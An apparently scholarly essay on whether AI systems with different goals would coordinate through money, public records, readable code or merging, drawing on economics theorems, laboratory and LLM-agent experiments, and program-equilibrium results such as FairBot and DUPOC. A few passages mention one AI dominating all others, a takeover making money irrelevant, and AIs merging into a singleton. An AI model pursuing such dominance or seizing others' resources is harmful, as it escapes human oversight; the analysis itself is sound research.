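# Money, verifiable commitments and merging as ways for AI systems to coordinate

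## The question: pay, promise or merge

AI systems with different goals can gain from working together, much as companies or countries do. They could pay one another, make promises that the other side can check, or merge into one system that pursues a mixture of their goals. People rely heavily on payment, partly because they cannot read each other's minds or merge into one person. It is an open question whether AI systems that could do both would still have a use for money.

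Wei Dai (2008) gave an early statement of the choice in *trade or merge?*, a message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. The message begins with two ordinary corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, of enforcing contracts, and of missing deals because one side knows something the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but increases agency costs, the costs of getting people to work for somebody else's ends. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) divides agency costs into three parts: what the person who delegates a task spends on monitoring, what the person who takes it on spends on guarantees of good behaviour, and the value still lost because the two would have decided differently. The paper holds that such costs arise in any cooperative effort, including the writing of the paper itself.

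Dai suggested that two AIs face the same choice but with different costs. To merge, they would build a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes), and hand over all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI would have only the agreed goal, whereas a merged corporation still consists of people with their own ambitions and so has continuing agency costs. The founders would need to check the new AI once, during construction, and Dai thought this looked much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running. If that is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a "singleton", a single agent with no rivals. AIs that cannot merge could achieve nearly the same result if each rewrote itself to pursue the common goal and a trusted third party verified the change. Dai noted that this process might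 stop at two blocs, because no third party would be left to verify the last deal.

Coase made a similar comparison in economics in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). He asked why firms exist if markets can coordinate production, and answered that using a market is costly because somebody has to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. He also asked why one big firm does not carry on all production. Part of his answer was that, as a firm grows, each extra transaction may cost more to organise, and the person in charge begins to make mistakes and put resources to less valuable uses. Dai's argument weakens the first of these limits, to the extent that conflicting aims cause it. It does not remove the second, since an agent with one goal can still misjudge where its resources do most good. Merging also depends heavily on the single check at the start, because founders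 who get it wrong have already given away everything they could have traded with.

Dai's message does not mention money, but it suggests that merged AIs would not need it, because money serves trade and merging would replace trade. In *The Theory of Money and Credit*, Ludwig von Mises (1912) similarly argued that money would be useless inside a single self-sufficient household. He thought it would also be unnecessary in an economy where a central body controlled production and distribution and people could not swap what they received. A merged AI resembles that household. It is less clear whether AIs would go as far as merging, or whether separate agents with checkable promises could also do without money.

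### A data centre and a laboratory

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper on markets for AI agents, includes a scenario in which advanced agents do science for different organisations and need a way to compensate one another for resources. In a simplified version, system A owns a data centre and aims to solve as many protein structures as possible, while system B owns a robotic laboratory and aims to discover as many new alloys as possible. A week of B's laboratory time would let A solve three more structures, and a week of A's computing would let B discover three more alloys. Giving up a week of its own resource would mean one fewer structure for A, or one fewer alloy for B.

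A's utility function is the number of proteins. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the agent acts to make that number as high as possible on average. A is therefore indifferent between two proteins for certain and an even chance of four or none. B's function counts alloys, and the set-up doesn't specify how many alloys are worth one protein. Real systems may not fit this model. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that AIs look increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions, in which case the idea of merging utility functions would apply to AIs little better than it does to people.

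Each system can deliver the promised week or withhold it:

| | B delivers | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A delivers | A +2, B +2 | A −1, B +3 |
| A withholds | A +3, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. The outcome in which both parties withhold is not Pareto-efficient, because both would do better if both delivered. The other three outcomes are, including the two in which only one party delivers, so an efficient outcome can still be unfair.

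But A ends up with one more protein by withholding than by delivering, whatever B does. It gets three instead of two if B delivers, and zero instead of minus one if B does not. B faces the same choice. If the two act only once, separately, and cannot commit themselves beforehand, both withhold and lose the gains from cooperation. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma. A binding commitment, meaning a promise that its maker cannot break or never gains by breaking, would solve it. Suppose each system can bind itself to deliver if and only if the other does. Then either both deliver or both withhold, and both do better by delivering.

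Even when contracts enforce themselves perfectly, a deal can fail because of private information, meaning facts about its own values, costs or strength that one party knows and the other does not. Suppose only B knows whether giving up a week of laboratory time would lose it one alloy or four. If it would lose four, one week of computing is too little, and B needs two weeks, worth six alloys, to come out ahead. A would still benefit from that trade, since it would gain three proteins and give up two. But B has a reason to claim the higher loss even when it would lose only one alloy, because it would then net five alloys instead of two. If A offers two weeks, it is sure to net one protein. If it offers one week, it nets two proteins when B's loss is low and nothing when B's loss is high, which is the better bet if the low loss is more likely than not. In that case A offers one week, and if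 B would really lose four alloys, the deal collapses even though both would have gained from a two-week offer. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, reports that bargaining theory finds two main obstacles to deals between fully rational actors, missing commitment and private information.

So far each system has wanted what the other owns. Now suppose A still wants what B has, but B wants rare metals instead of A's computing. A third system, C, has the metals and wants computing. Jevons (1875), in *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange*, described a hunter who has plenty of game and needs arms, but finds that the people with arms already have enough meat. Barter requires what Jevons called a "double coincidence" of wants, which A and B lack. The classic remedy is money, a token with no use of its own that people accept because they expect others to accept it later. A pays B in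 tokens, B uses them to buy metals from C, and C uses them to buy computing from A. If the three systems knew all this and could bind themselves, they might arrange a three-way swap instead. With thousands of systems, finding such a loop and getting everyone in it to agree is much harder.

*Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, by Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas, describes an experiment in which present-day language-model agents each had one good, wanted another and could take one action per round. Barter worked in the smallest groups, but with eight to twelve agents fewer than half of the transactions succeeded. A central planner helped slightly. IOUs helped less than Krishnan and Imas had hoped, and never turned into money. Success reached 100 per cent only when they introduced money through an exchange where agents posted bids and offers. This added a currency, a marketplace and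 visible prices together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. The agents also could not reliably inspect one another or merge, the abilities at issue here.

### Currency, prices, side payments and property

Much of the debate also bundles these things together. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an essay on LessWrong, asks in one paragraph whether artificial general intelligence will need currency, prices, contracts or property rights, and dismisses all four as vestigial in a unified intelligence. The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won't Make Money Obsolete* points out that land in Tokyo and the hours of a skilled surgeon will stay scarce however productive AI becomes, and infers that money will stay too. Scarcity does require some way to decide who gets the land, but that way need not involve money.

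An agent could give up currency and keep prices, side payments and property. A price is the rate at which one good trades for another, so if A and B agree to trade two hours of computing for one hour of laboratory time, they have a price without a currency. Jevons calculated that a hundred goods have 4,950 such rates, one for every pair, and that traders would have to keep them all consistent. Traders need only 99 rates if they state every price in terms of one chosen good, and they can do this without ever handing that good over.

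A side payment is something of value that one party gives another to make a deal acceptable. In the version where B does want computing, suppose B could refit its laboratory in a way that gains A five proteins but loses B one alloy. B has no reason to agree. If A adds a week of computing to the offer, A ends up four proteins ahead and B two alloys ahead. The computing is a side payment, even though no money is involved. Such payments do not guarantee a good result, even when contracts are free and everyone has complete information. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, analysed games in which the players first make binding offers to pay one another depending on the moves they choose, and found that the outcome is not always efficient.

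Property doesn't need currency either. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their book on superhuman AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine two AIs that agree "This is mine, and that is yours" and leave each other's things alone until they have negotiated a trade. The agreement works equally well if they only ever barter.

Keeping the four apart makes it easier to see what each alternative to money would replace. The merger that Dai described puts all assets under one owner, so the parties no longer have separate property or any reason to pay each other. With checkable promises, the parties keep their separate property and may still want side payments, but whether those payments have to be in currency is an open question. Prices can also be used within a single owner's property. Coase mentioned that the sections of a department store may bid competitively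 for floor space, even though they belong to the same firm.

### Two positions and what they assume

One position is that inspection and merging make currency unnecessary. Agents that can verify each other's intentions, or jointly build a successor they both trust, would not need the institutions that people use to manage distrust. Yudkowsky and Soares describe both possibilities. Dai's later post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs that merged their utility functions would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves.

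The other position is that money stays useful wherever trust, verification and negotiation are costly, and that AI will lower these costs but not eliminate them. Krishnan and Imas defend money itself, while Assadi defends property rights among AIs on related grounds.

The disagreement arises only if there are several AI systems with comparable power and different goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict whether there will be several, since one AI might use a head start to dominate all the others. Assadi thinks such a rapid takeover is unlikely but accepts that it would leave no coordination problem to solve, because only one agent would matter. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts that money will persist, except if a single AI system does all economic planning. In *Will artificial intelligence kill off money?*, the economist Jean-Pierre Landau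 describes an AI of that kind, which would compare millions of possible economic equilibria and pick the one it prefers. Landau suggests that the best sign of an AI takeover would be money becoming irrelevant.

The question of whether to pay, promise or merge depends on the systems having different goals and comparable power. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai observed that copies of one AI, all loyal to the same person, could run large parts of an economy with little coordination overhead, without merging and without explicit utility functions. They would still have to divide up scarce resources, but no copy would have a motive to cheat another. If the systems had different goals but one could easily seize B's laboratory, it would have no need to pay for it or to give B's alloys any weight in a shared goal.

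## What money does, and when a public record can replace it

If A, B and C can bind themselves to a three-way swap, none of them needs a token. A token lets its holder prove later that they have earned something, but here everyone already knows what they will receive.

Kocherlakota and Wallace (1996) point out in *Optimal Allocations With Incomplete Record-Keeping and No Commitment* that the same holds for a whole economy. People in their model meet in random pairs. In some pairs, one person can make what the other wants, but this is never true of both people in a pair. If an outside authority could enforce its instructions, it would tell every such producer to make the efficient amount and give it away. People would sometimes give and sometimes receive, and would come out ahead over time. They would not have to search for a loop of traders whose wants fit together, because the rule "give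 when you can" would cover every meeting.

Economists call money essential when it makes possible outcomes that people could not reach without it. Money is not essential if promises can be fully enforced. Without enforcement, a producer who gives something up today will want something in return later, and she will then need to show that she deserves it. She can do this with a coin or with a public record, which is a shared history of who did what for whom.

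### Kocherlakota's theorem

*Money is Memory* (Narayana Kocherlakota, 1996; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1998) proves that a complete record can do everything money can in a large class of economies where nobody can commit to anything. Money in these economies is a token in fixed supply with no use of its own. Memory means that each person knows the full history of her partners, their earlier partners, and so on. An allocation (who produces and who consumes what) is feasible only if nobody would gain by refusing to play their part. The paper shows that every allocation feasible with money is also feasible with memory. The converse holds in some economies, but in others some allocations are feasible only with memory, so Kocherlakota concluded that money is a primitive form of memory.

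Dentler (2026) lays out the proof in steps in *Money Is Memory*, lecture notes named after the theorem. The proof starts with an economy in which money circulates, then replaces the money with a full history of transactions that everyone has. People now make gifts instead of purchases, and the last step is to look for strategies that lead to the same transfers as before.

The recipe is easiest to follow in an economy where people live for two periods. The young have goods and the old have none. In the monetary version, the old buy goods from the young with coins, which the young will spend when they are old. In the gift version, every old person starts with the label "good". A young person who meets an old person with a good label gives her what the coins would have bought. If he refuses, his label becomes "bad", and the next generation gives him nothing when he is old. Refusing someone with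 a bad label carries no penalty.

A young person will follow this rule because it offers him the same trade he found worthwhile in the monetary economy. He gives up the same goods today and receives the same goods tomorrow, but he earns a label instead of a coin. The label needs no issuer and no promise, since anybody who has the history can work it out. Kocherlakota's *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, a less technical version of the argument, showed that this history can replace money in the three models economists most often use to study it.

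### A worked example

Dentler works through one of these models with numbers. The French make wine and want cigarettes, the Swedes make paper and want wine, and the Greeks make cigarettes and want paper. There are equally many of each, and none of the goods can be stored. Making a unit lowers the producer's utility by 0.2, and consuming a unit of the good she wants raises it by 1. Everyone meets one random person per period. No pair can barter, because no two people each make what the other wants, but a person has a one-in-three chance of meeting someone who wants her product and the same chance of meeting someone who makes what she wants.

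How much people care about the future matters here, and the discount factor, β, measures this. It is the value today of one unit of benefit next period. With β = 0.7, a benefit of 1 next period is worth 0.7 now.

Suppose half the people start with a coin. Nobody can hold more than one, and people who hold a coin cannot produce. A person with a coin can buy only if she meets the right nationality (a chance of one third) and that person has no coin (a chance of one half), so she buys with probability one sixth. A person without a coin sells with the same probability. Write V₁ for the lifetime value of having a coin and V₀ for the lifetime value of having none:

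V₁ = 1/6 × (1 + βV₀) + 5/6 × βV₁

V₀ = 1/6 × (−0.2 + βV₁) + 5/6 × βV₀

Subtracting one line from the other gives the value of a coin, V₁ − V₀ = 1.2 / (6 − 4β). A producer accepts the coin if its value next period, discounted to today, is at least her cost of 0.2. That requires β to be at least 0.6. At β = 0.6 the coin is worth 1/3, so its discounted value is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, which equals her cost.

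Labels can reproduce this economy exactly. People who would have started with a coin start with the label "good", and the rest with "bad". When someone with a bad label meets someone with a good label who wants her product, she makes it and gives it to him, and the two swap labels. A good label is worth V₁ and a bad one V₀, so anyone who would have worked for a coin will work for the label.

But people with a full record can do better than copy. They can adopt the rule that everyone produces whenever a partner wants the product, and that a refusal ends all future trade. A person then produces in a third of her meetings, consumes in a third and does nothing in the rest, so her lifetime value is V = 0.8 / (3(1 − β)). Refusing gains her 0.2 today but loses her βV, so she cooperates if β is at least 3/7, or about 0.43.

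| | Lowest β that sustains trade | Lifetime value at β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, for someone who has one | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Coins, for someone who has none | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Full record, for everyone | 0.43 | 0.89 |

Between 0.43 and 0.6, a record can sustain trade but coins cannot. Above 0.6, both work, but everyone prefers the record, even those who would have started with a coin.

Coins do worse partly because a trade requires a buyer with a coin and a seller without one. This happens in only a quarter of the meetings where production would be worthwhile. The average of 0.41 and 0.03 is 0.22, a quarter of 0.89. Dentler notes that this limitation comes from the one-coin rule, which keeps the mathematics simple, and not from money itself. But money itself is also limited, because it can reward only what people have already done. Someone who has run out of coins gets nothing, even if she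 would gladly produce for the next person she meets.

### When money becomes essential

Money is essential only if commitment and record-keeping both fall short. Weak commitment alone is not enough, even though cash might seem to allow a larger trade than credit when buyers can't be trusted to repay. *Money and Credit with Limited Commitment and Theft* (Sanches and Williamson, 2009) considers a seller who meets a buyer with nothing to offer but a promise to repay. The seller will limit the loan because the buyer might default, whereas paying cash involves no promise.

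They found that cash brings no improvement when the public record is perfect, because sellers who can see that a buyer has defaulted can refuse to take his money as well as to give him credit. A government can't fix this by taxing some money away to raise the value of the rest, since people who would default on a loan would also default on the tax. Money becomes useful once some meetings go unrecorded, but the same gaps in the record let thieves escape detection, so money also needs some protection against theft.

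A public record can also be complete but updated late. In the model by Kocherlakota and Wallace, the record is updated only occasionally, and someone who cheats can carry on as normal until the next update. Money is unnecessary if the record is always current, but if it is never updated, nobody can give credit and all trade needs money. Between those extremes, the best arrangement generally uses both money and credit.

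The theorem also does not cover every financial asset. A bond is a promise by its issuer, and Dentler points out that a record of past gifts cannot make the issuer keep it. The same is true of stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for ordinary currency. Stablecoins run on blockchains, public ledgers that come close to the record in Kocherlakota's theorem, but an issuer can still steal the reserves.

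Kocherlakota's record is very detailed, since it includes the histories of a partner's partners. Araujo and Camargo (2009), in *Money versus Memory II*, showed that much less can be enough. In their model, each person sees only her current partner's own past, and even the most recent period will do if people are patient. A producer always helps a partner who behaved properly last time, but helps one who refused only with a certain probability, set so that helping and refusing are equally good for the producer. With the numbers from the wine, paper and cigarettes example, their condition requires a β of at least 0.6. At 0.7, somebody who refused last period would get help one time in seven. That threat is enough to make everyone produce whenever a partner wants the product, and everyone gets the full 0.89.

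However, the record has to show what people had the chance to do as well as what they did. Araujo and Camargo prove that if it lists only past production, and some meetings offer no opportunity to produce, then no equilibrium is fully efficient. An empty entry could mean that a person refused to produce or that they had no chance to. Punishing everyone with an empty entry is wasteful, but without any punishment people have no reason to produce. A ledger of deliveries among AI systems could have the same flaw if it showed that the laboratory delivered nothing in March but not whether anybody had requested anything.

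Money can do better than such a record. In the economy of young and old, suppose the young person sometimes cannot make what the old person wants. The old person is about to leave the economy and has no further use for her coin, so she is willing to give it to a young person who produced for her or to one who could not. She keeps it only if he could have produced and refused. Having a coin in old age therefore shows that a person did not refuse anyone.

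This solution depends on the old person not caring what happens to her coin. Araujo and Camargo report a later result by Kocherlakota (2002) that covers many more settings. If money is perfectly divisible, the digits of a person's balance can encode everything she has done, so the balance alone is a complete record.

### Tokens against records in the laboratory

The theorem shows that with a good public record, people can reach an efficient outcome, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, because these models also have an equilibrium in which everyone refuses everyone else, and many in between. *Money is more than memory* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020) tested whether people do as well with a record as with tokens.

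The experiment had 456 subjects at two American universities, in groups of eight. In each period the group split into four random pairs, each with one producer and one consumer, and everybody changed roles for the next period. If the producer helped, she got nothing and the consumer got 20 points. If she refused, she got 6 and the consumer got 4. Helping therefore doubled the pair's total but left the producer 6 points worse off. Subjects could not communicate or identify their partners. Each game ran for 20 periods and then continued with a 75 per cent chance after every further period, which serves as a discount factor of 0.75. Each session had five games, with new groups for each game.

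In theory the groups needed neither tool to cooperate. After every period they learned whether the outcome was the same in all four pairs, so they could tacitly agree to stop helping as soon as anyone refused. This threat sustains full cooperation at any discount factor of 0.375 or more.

Some groups played without tokens or a public record. Other groups had four tokens, one for each person who started as a consumer. Consumers could offer a token in exchange for help or give it to someone who had refused to help, and the instructions never mentioned money. Still other groups had a public record, a balance for each person that the computer raised by one when she gave help and lowered by one when she received it. Partners could see only whether a balance was above zero. Subjects could have treated the balances exactly like tokens by helping only when the consumer's balance was above zero and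 their own was not.

The table shows the share of meetings in which the producer helped, in the last of the five games. Experienced subjects had taken part in the same version before.

| | New subjects | Experienced subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tool | 47% | 29% |
| Public balances | 60% | 55% |
| Tokens | 72% | 95% |
| Both | 62% | 86% |

The figures for experienced subjects are striking, but each comes from a single session of 24 people. Habits from everyday life do not seem to explain the advantage of tokens. In the first game, new subjects with tokens cooperated less than those with neither tool, and they learned to trade tokens for help only with practice.

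Bigoni and colleagues attribute the result to the scarcity of tokens. A producer who refuses to help ends the period without a token, so in the next period she is a consumer with nothing to offer. The same happens to a producer who helps someone without a token. Free riders and those who help them are therefore both penalised without anyone having to decide to punish them. With balances, helping always raised the helper's balance, even if the person she helped was deep in deficit, so free riders could keep receiving help as their own balances fell further below zero. Subjects who rarely helped had the highest average earnings in the groups with balances and the lowest in the groups with tokens, where only 8 per cent of subjects behaved that way.

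To test this explanation, the experimenters ran a version in which a consumer without a token could create one at will. Tokens changed hands in 59 per cent of meetings, but cooperation was lower than with balances. This version had only 48 subjects, but it is good evidence that tokens helped because their supply was limited, not because they gave subjects something to hand over. When subjects had both tokens and balances, they traded tokens and mostly ignored the balances. They cooperated less than subjects who had only tokens, perhaps because they first had to settle on which tool to use.

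The explanation can be made formal by supposing that a share p of people do not calculate, and instead help everyone or help whenever it raises their balance. Free riding then becomes more rewarding, and the minimum discount factor that sustains trade rises from 0.375 to 0.375 / (1 − p). Bigoni and colleagues estimated p at 22 per cent with tokens and 45 per cent with balances, which gives thresholds of about 0.48 and 0.68. Both are below 0.75, so by this calculation people with balances still had a reason, though a weaker one, to trade as people with tokens did. The model explains why free riding was more tempting with balances, but not fully why the trading pattern failed to appear.

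The experiment tested a much cruder record than the one in the theorem. It used a running balance, which, unlike a full history, cannot show whether someone who refused to help had turned away a free rider or an honest partner. Bigoni and colleagues kept the record coarse on purpose, because the theory is about strangers, and in groups of eight a detailed history would have let subjects recognise one another. Balances could also be made to work like tokens, by not letting them fall below zero and by giving credit only for helping people whose balance is positive. But such balances would be a currency in electronic form, since they would be scarce, would pass from buyer to seller, and would have no other use.

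AI agents would probably do better with a record than these students did. They could process full histories instead of a single number, and they could follow the labelling rule exactly, without making exceptions for partners who have run out of credit. A developer could install the same rule in thousands of agents, so they would not have to settle on one equilibrium among many. Agents that can read each other's code might not need a history at all.

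These advantages are weaker if the agents come from different developers, who would first have to agree on a rule. Language models might also share the human tendency to help people who don't deserve it, since they learn from human writing and their developers train them to be helpful. And trading with tokens is very simple, because a producer only has to check whether the partner can pay.

Language models may not behave like human traders. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that put them in a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both announce prices. Economists have run this experiment with people since the 1960s. Markets of language models moved towards the competitive outcome less reliably than markets of people.

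### Artificial agents in economies with money

Artificial agents can learn to use money without anyone explaining it to them. *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy* (Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent, 1990) simulated 150 agents of three types. Each type wanted a good it could not make, and, as in the example with wine, no two types could each supply what the other wanted. The goods did not spoil, but storing them cost 0.1, 1 or 20 units per period depending on the good, and an agent could carry only one item at a time.

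The agents started with no strategy. Each type had a list of if-then rules, such as "if I hold good 2 and my partner holds good 1, offer to trade", and every rule had a score. An agent followed the applicable rule with the highest score, and that score then rose or fell with the results. Part of the reward for consuming a good went to the rules that had made the purchase possible, so an agent could learn to accept something now in order to make a later trade.

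Good 1, the cheapest to store, became money. Type 2 agents did not consume it but learned to accept it and trade it on. In theory they should hold it half the time. In QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an online lecture that rebuilds the simulations, they held it 53 per cent of the time after 1,000 periods.

Marimon and colleagues then added an item that nobody could consume and that cost nothing to store, and gave 48 units of it to randomly chosen agents. The agents quickly learned to accept it too. But when good 1 was almost free to store, the economy did not settle down, probably because good 1 was nearly as convenient as the added item.

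The agents also missed opportunities that took more foresight. When Marimon and colleagues raised the value of consumption from 100 to 500, the theory for patient agents predicted that type 1 would accept even good 3, the most expensive to store, to trade it on quickly. The agents did not learn to do this. QuantEcon found the same failure and traced it to a rule that amounted to "consume whatever you are holding". An agent that follows this rule wastes good 3 before it can learn what it could get for it in trade. Marimon and colleagues mention that 25 of 30 runs reached the predicted pattern with a different learning method, so the way agents learn can affect what they use as money.

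These agents could see only what a partner was carrying, not anyone's history, and they could hardly trade without some medium of exchange. The simulations therefore show that money can emerge among very simple agents, but not that agents with a good record would want it. *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (2025), a review of this research, objects that such models treat money only as a medium of exchange that solves the problems of barter. It finds that money with no use of its own fits awkwardly into that framework.

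More capable learners do not always develop money. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), neural-network agents had to learn by trial and error what to produce, whom to trade with and at what price. They learned to barter but did not adopt any good as a currency. The language models in Krishnan and Imas's experiment did not turn their IOUs into money either.

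Other experiments with language models include money from the start. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes a simulated town in which 100 agents earn and spend for 26 weeks, and a ledger tracks every transaction. Researchers can use the ledger to study prices and wages in detail, but because the agents were given money, the simulation can't show whether they would have invented it or could have managed without it.

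*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) comes closer to the question, because its experiment made a token that agents had been exchanging useless. The experiment put language models in groups of six for 25 simulated days. Each agent began with 38 units of "energy" and lost 3 per day, plus a small amount every time it called the underlying model. An agent that ran out was eliminated. Agents could earn energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but there were only three a day, and in most versions an elected agent decided who worked on them. Agents could also talk, vote and send each other energy, but they were not instructed to trade.

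When there was no work to do, the agents sent each other many messages but no energy. With work available, they made 86 energy transfers across 12 groups, including loans and gifts to agents that were about to run out. Two of the groups made no transfers.

Energy in these groups was not money in the strict sense, because agents needed it to survive. In four further groups, Zhang and Shang made energy symbolic, a token with no use of its own. Agents still had a balance and could transfer it, but running out no longer had consequences. Agents made one transfer, compared with 41 in matching groups where energy mattered. They still competed for the puzzles, but they used favours, making 36 promises of access to work and five exchanges of votes for access.

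This partly fits the theory. Six agents that talk every day and can learn who did what have something close to a public record, and Kocherlakota's theorem implies that such a group can do without money. But the token may also have failed for a simpler reason. Money is worth accepting only if others accept it, so a group can get stuck with nobody accepting it, even if everyone would benefit from using it. It is also unclear whether the favours were a good substitute. The agents kept only nine of their 36 promises of access, though Zhang and Shang counted just one strict breach. The longest time an agent went without work also rose by almost four days.

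## Reading each other's code before acting

Coins and records both give agents a reason to help today, because helping affects how others will treat them later. That cannot work for a deal that happens only once, such as a single swap of computing for laboratory time between A and B. Software agents may have another option if they can read each other's programs before acting, because each can then make its action depend on what it finds.

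*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a setting in which each agent's owner submits a program instead of choosing actions directly, and a computer runs all the programs. Because a program is also a text file, one program can read another and compare it with itself. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each owner, in which no owner would gain by replacing only their own program.

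### Programs that recognise copies of themselves

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between A and B, each system gets 2 if both deliver and 0 if both withhold. If only one delivers, it gets −1 and the other gets 3.

Suppose both owners submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, deliver. Otherwise, withhold." The texts match, so both systems deliver and get 2. If A's owner submits anything else, the texts differ and B withholds. A then gets 0 by withholding or −1 by delivering, so its owner has no reason to switch. The same is true for B's owner. The two systems therefore cooperate in a single meeting, without a token or a record.

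The program is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to work by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998). Tennenholtz also proved a general theorem that if players can reach an outcome by choosing their moves independently, at random if they like, and it gives each player at least its threat point, then some program equilibrium produces that outcome. A player's threat point is the most it can get when everyone else does their worst to it. For A and B this is 0, since either can always withhold.

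This includes lopsided outcomes. Suppose both owners submit a program with the rule "if the other program is identical to this one, A delivers and B tosses a coin to decide whether to deliver; otherwise, withhold". A always gives up 1 and receives 3 half the time, so it gets 0.5 on average, while B gets 2.5. A's owner may dislike this, but if it submitted any other program, A would get at most 0.

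The copy program recognises only exact copies of itself. If B's engineers add a comment to their version, or write the same rule in another programming language, both systems withhold. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Owners could give each program a list of approved partners, but then people, rather than the programs, would have to work out in advance which partners to trust.

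A more flexible program could run the other program to see what it does, and then do the same. But when two such programs meet, A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a fix in which the program cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If that probability is 5 per cent, a chain of simulations averages 20 runs, ending when one cooperates outright, and every program further up the chain then copies it. However, the program also cooperates 5 per cent of the time with a system that never cooperates. The method gets harder with more participants. If each of three systems simulates the other two, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so their number grows exponentially.

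### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

The outcome is less clear when two FairBots, A and B, meet. Each delivers only if it can prove that the other delivers, so A seems to need a proof about B's proof about A's proof, and so on. No finite proof could contain all of that, which suggests that both proof searches fail and both systems withhold.

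In fact, both deliver because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. By this theorem, if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both systems deliver" had a proof, both FairBots would find it and deliver, so the statement would be true. The code of the two programs is enough to establish this. By Löb's theorem, the statement has a proof, and the FairBots find it.

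Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) summarise the proof in words in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. The proof avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, here called S: "If S has a proof, then both systems deliver."

1. Suppose S has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the systems can also prove that S has one. Together with S itself, this proves that both systems deliver.
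2. The systems find that proof, and so they deliver. This means that if S has a proof, both systems deliver.
3. But that is exactly what S states, so the first two steps have just proved S.
4. Since S now has a proof, both systems deliver.

The argument never has to go through proofs about proofs about proofs, because S refers to itself directly.

FairBot has unlimited time to search for a proof, which no real program has. Critch and colleagues study a version called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which stops after checking every proof up to a certain length. They show that two DUPOCs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. When they described the case to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95 per cent guessed that both programs would defect.

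Critch and colleagues also study CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), a program that seems kinder. But two CUPODs defect against each other, because they look for a proof of defection, and the statement that both will defect is self-fulfilling. They suggest that institutions about to open their inner workings to each other should first move from CUPOD-like policies to DUPOC-like ones.

They left open what happens when the two kinds meet. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the question with a computer-checked proof. The two programs are mirror images, with cooperation and defection swapped, so they must take opposite actions. No program can exploit DUPOC, so DUPOC must defect while CUPOD cooperates. The table shows what the program in each row gets against the program in each column when the limits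 on proof length are high enough.

| | Always deliver | Always withhold | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always deliver | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Always withhold | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DUPOC | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| CUPOD | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

No program can get more than 2 against DUPOC, so two DUPOCs form a program equilibrium. Unlike the copy program, DUPOCs do not need identical code to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, use different proof systems.

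DUPOC rewards only cooperation that it can verify, so a system that would deliver gets nothing if its code is too tangled for DUPOC to analyse within its limit. The search for a proof can also be slow, because trying every possible string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that a program can save nearly all of this time by checking a known proof first, though the details of that proof will depend on how engineers have built each system.

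Some useful checks are harder still. DUPOC delivers to systems that always deliver, when it could withhold and get 3. PrudentBot, another design by Barasz and colleagues, avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program would withhold from one that always withholds. If proofs can be any length, two PrudentBots deliver to each other. If proof length is limited, Duclaux and colleagues found that the outcome depends on an open question in logic, because each PrudentBot has to prove that another program's search will fail, which may take a longer proof than the limit allows.

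### Which job of money code can do

Readable code can show whom an agent will help in the future, whereas a coin shows that its holder helped somebody in the past. In the economy of wine, paper and cigarettes, someone who had run out of coins could use readable code to prove that she would produce for the next person she met.

Suppose every agent in that economy runs a program that produces for any partner whose program follows the same rule. An agent whose program refuses to produce then gets nothing from anybody. In each period, an agent with the cooperative program has a one-in-three chance of consuming, which adds 1 to its payoff, and a one-in-three chance of producing, which subtracts 0.2, so it gains about 0.27 on average. Even agents that care only about the present period would therefore choose the cooperative program, whereas cooperation required a discount factor of at least 0.6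 with coins and at least 0.43 with a full record.

Code can therefore replace money in one respect, by giving agents a reason to help now so that they receive help later. But the calculation assumes that agents choose their programs before they know who will need help, and cannot change them afterwards. An agent that could switch programs when its turn came to produce would gain 0.2 by refusing, and its partner would have no way to punish it.

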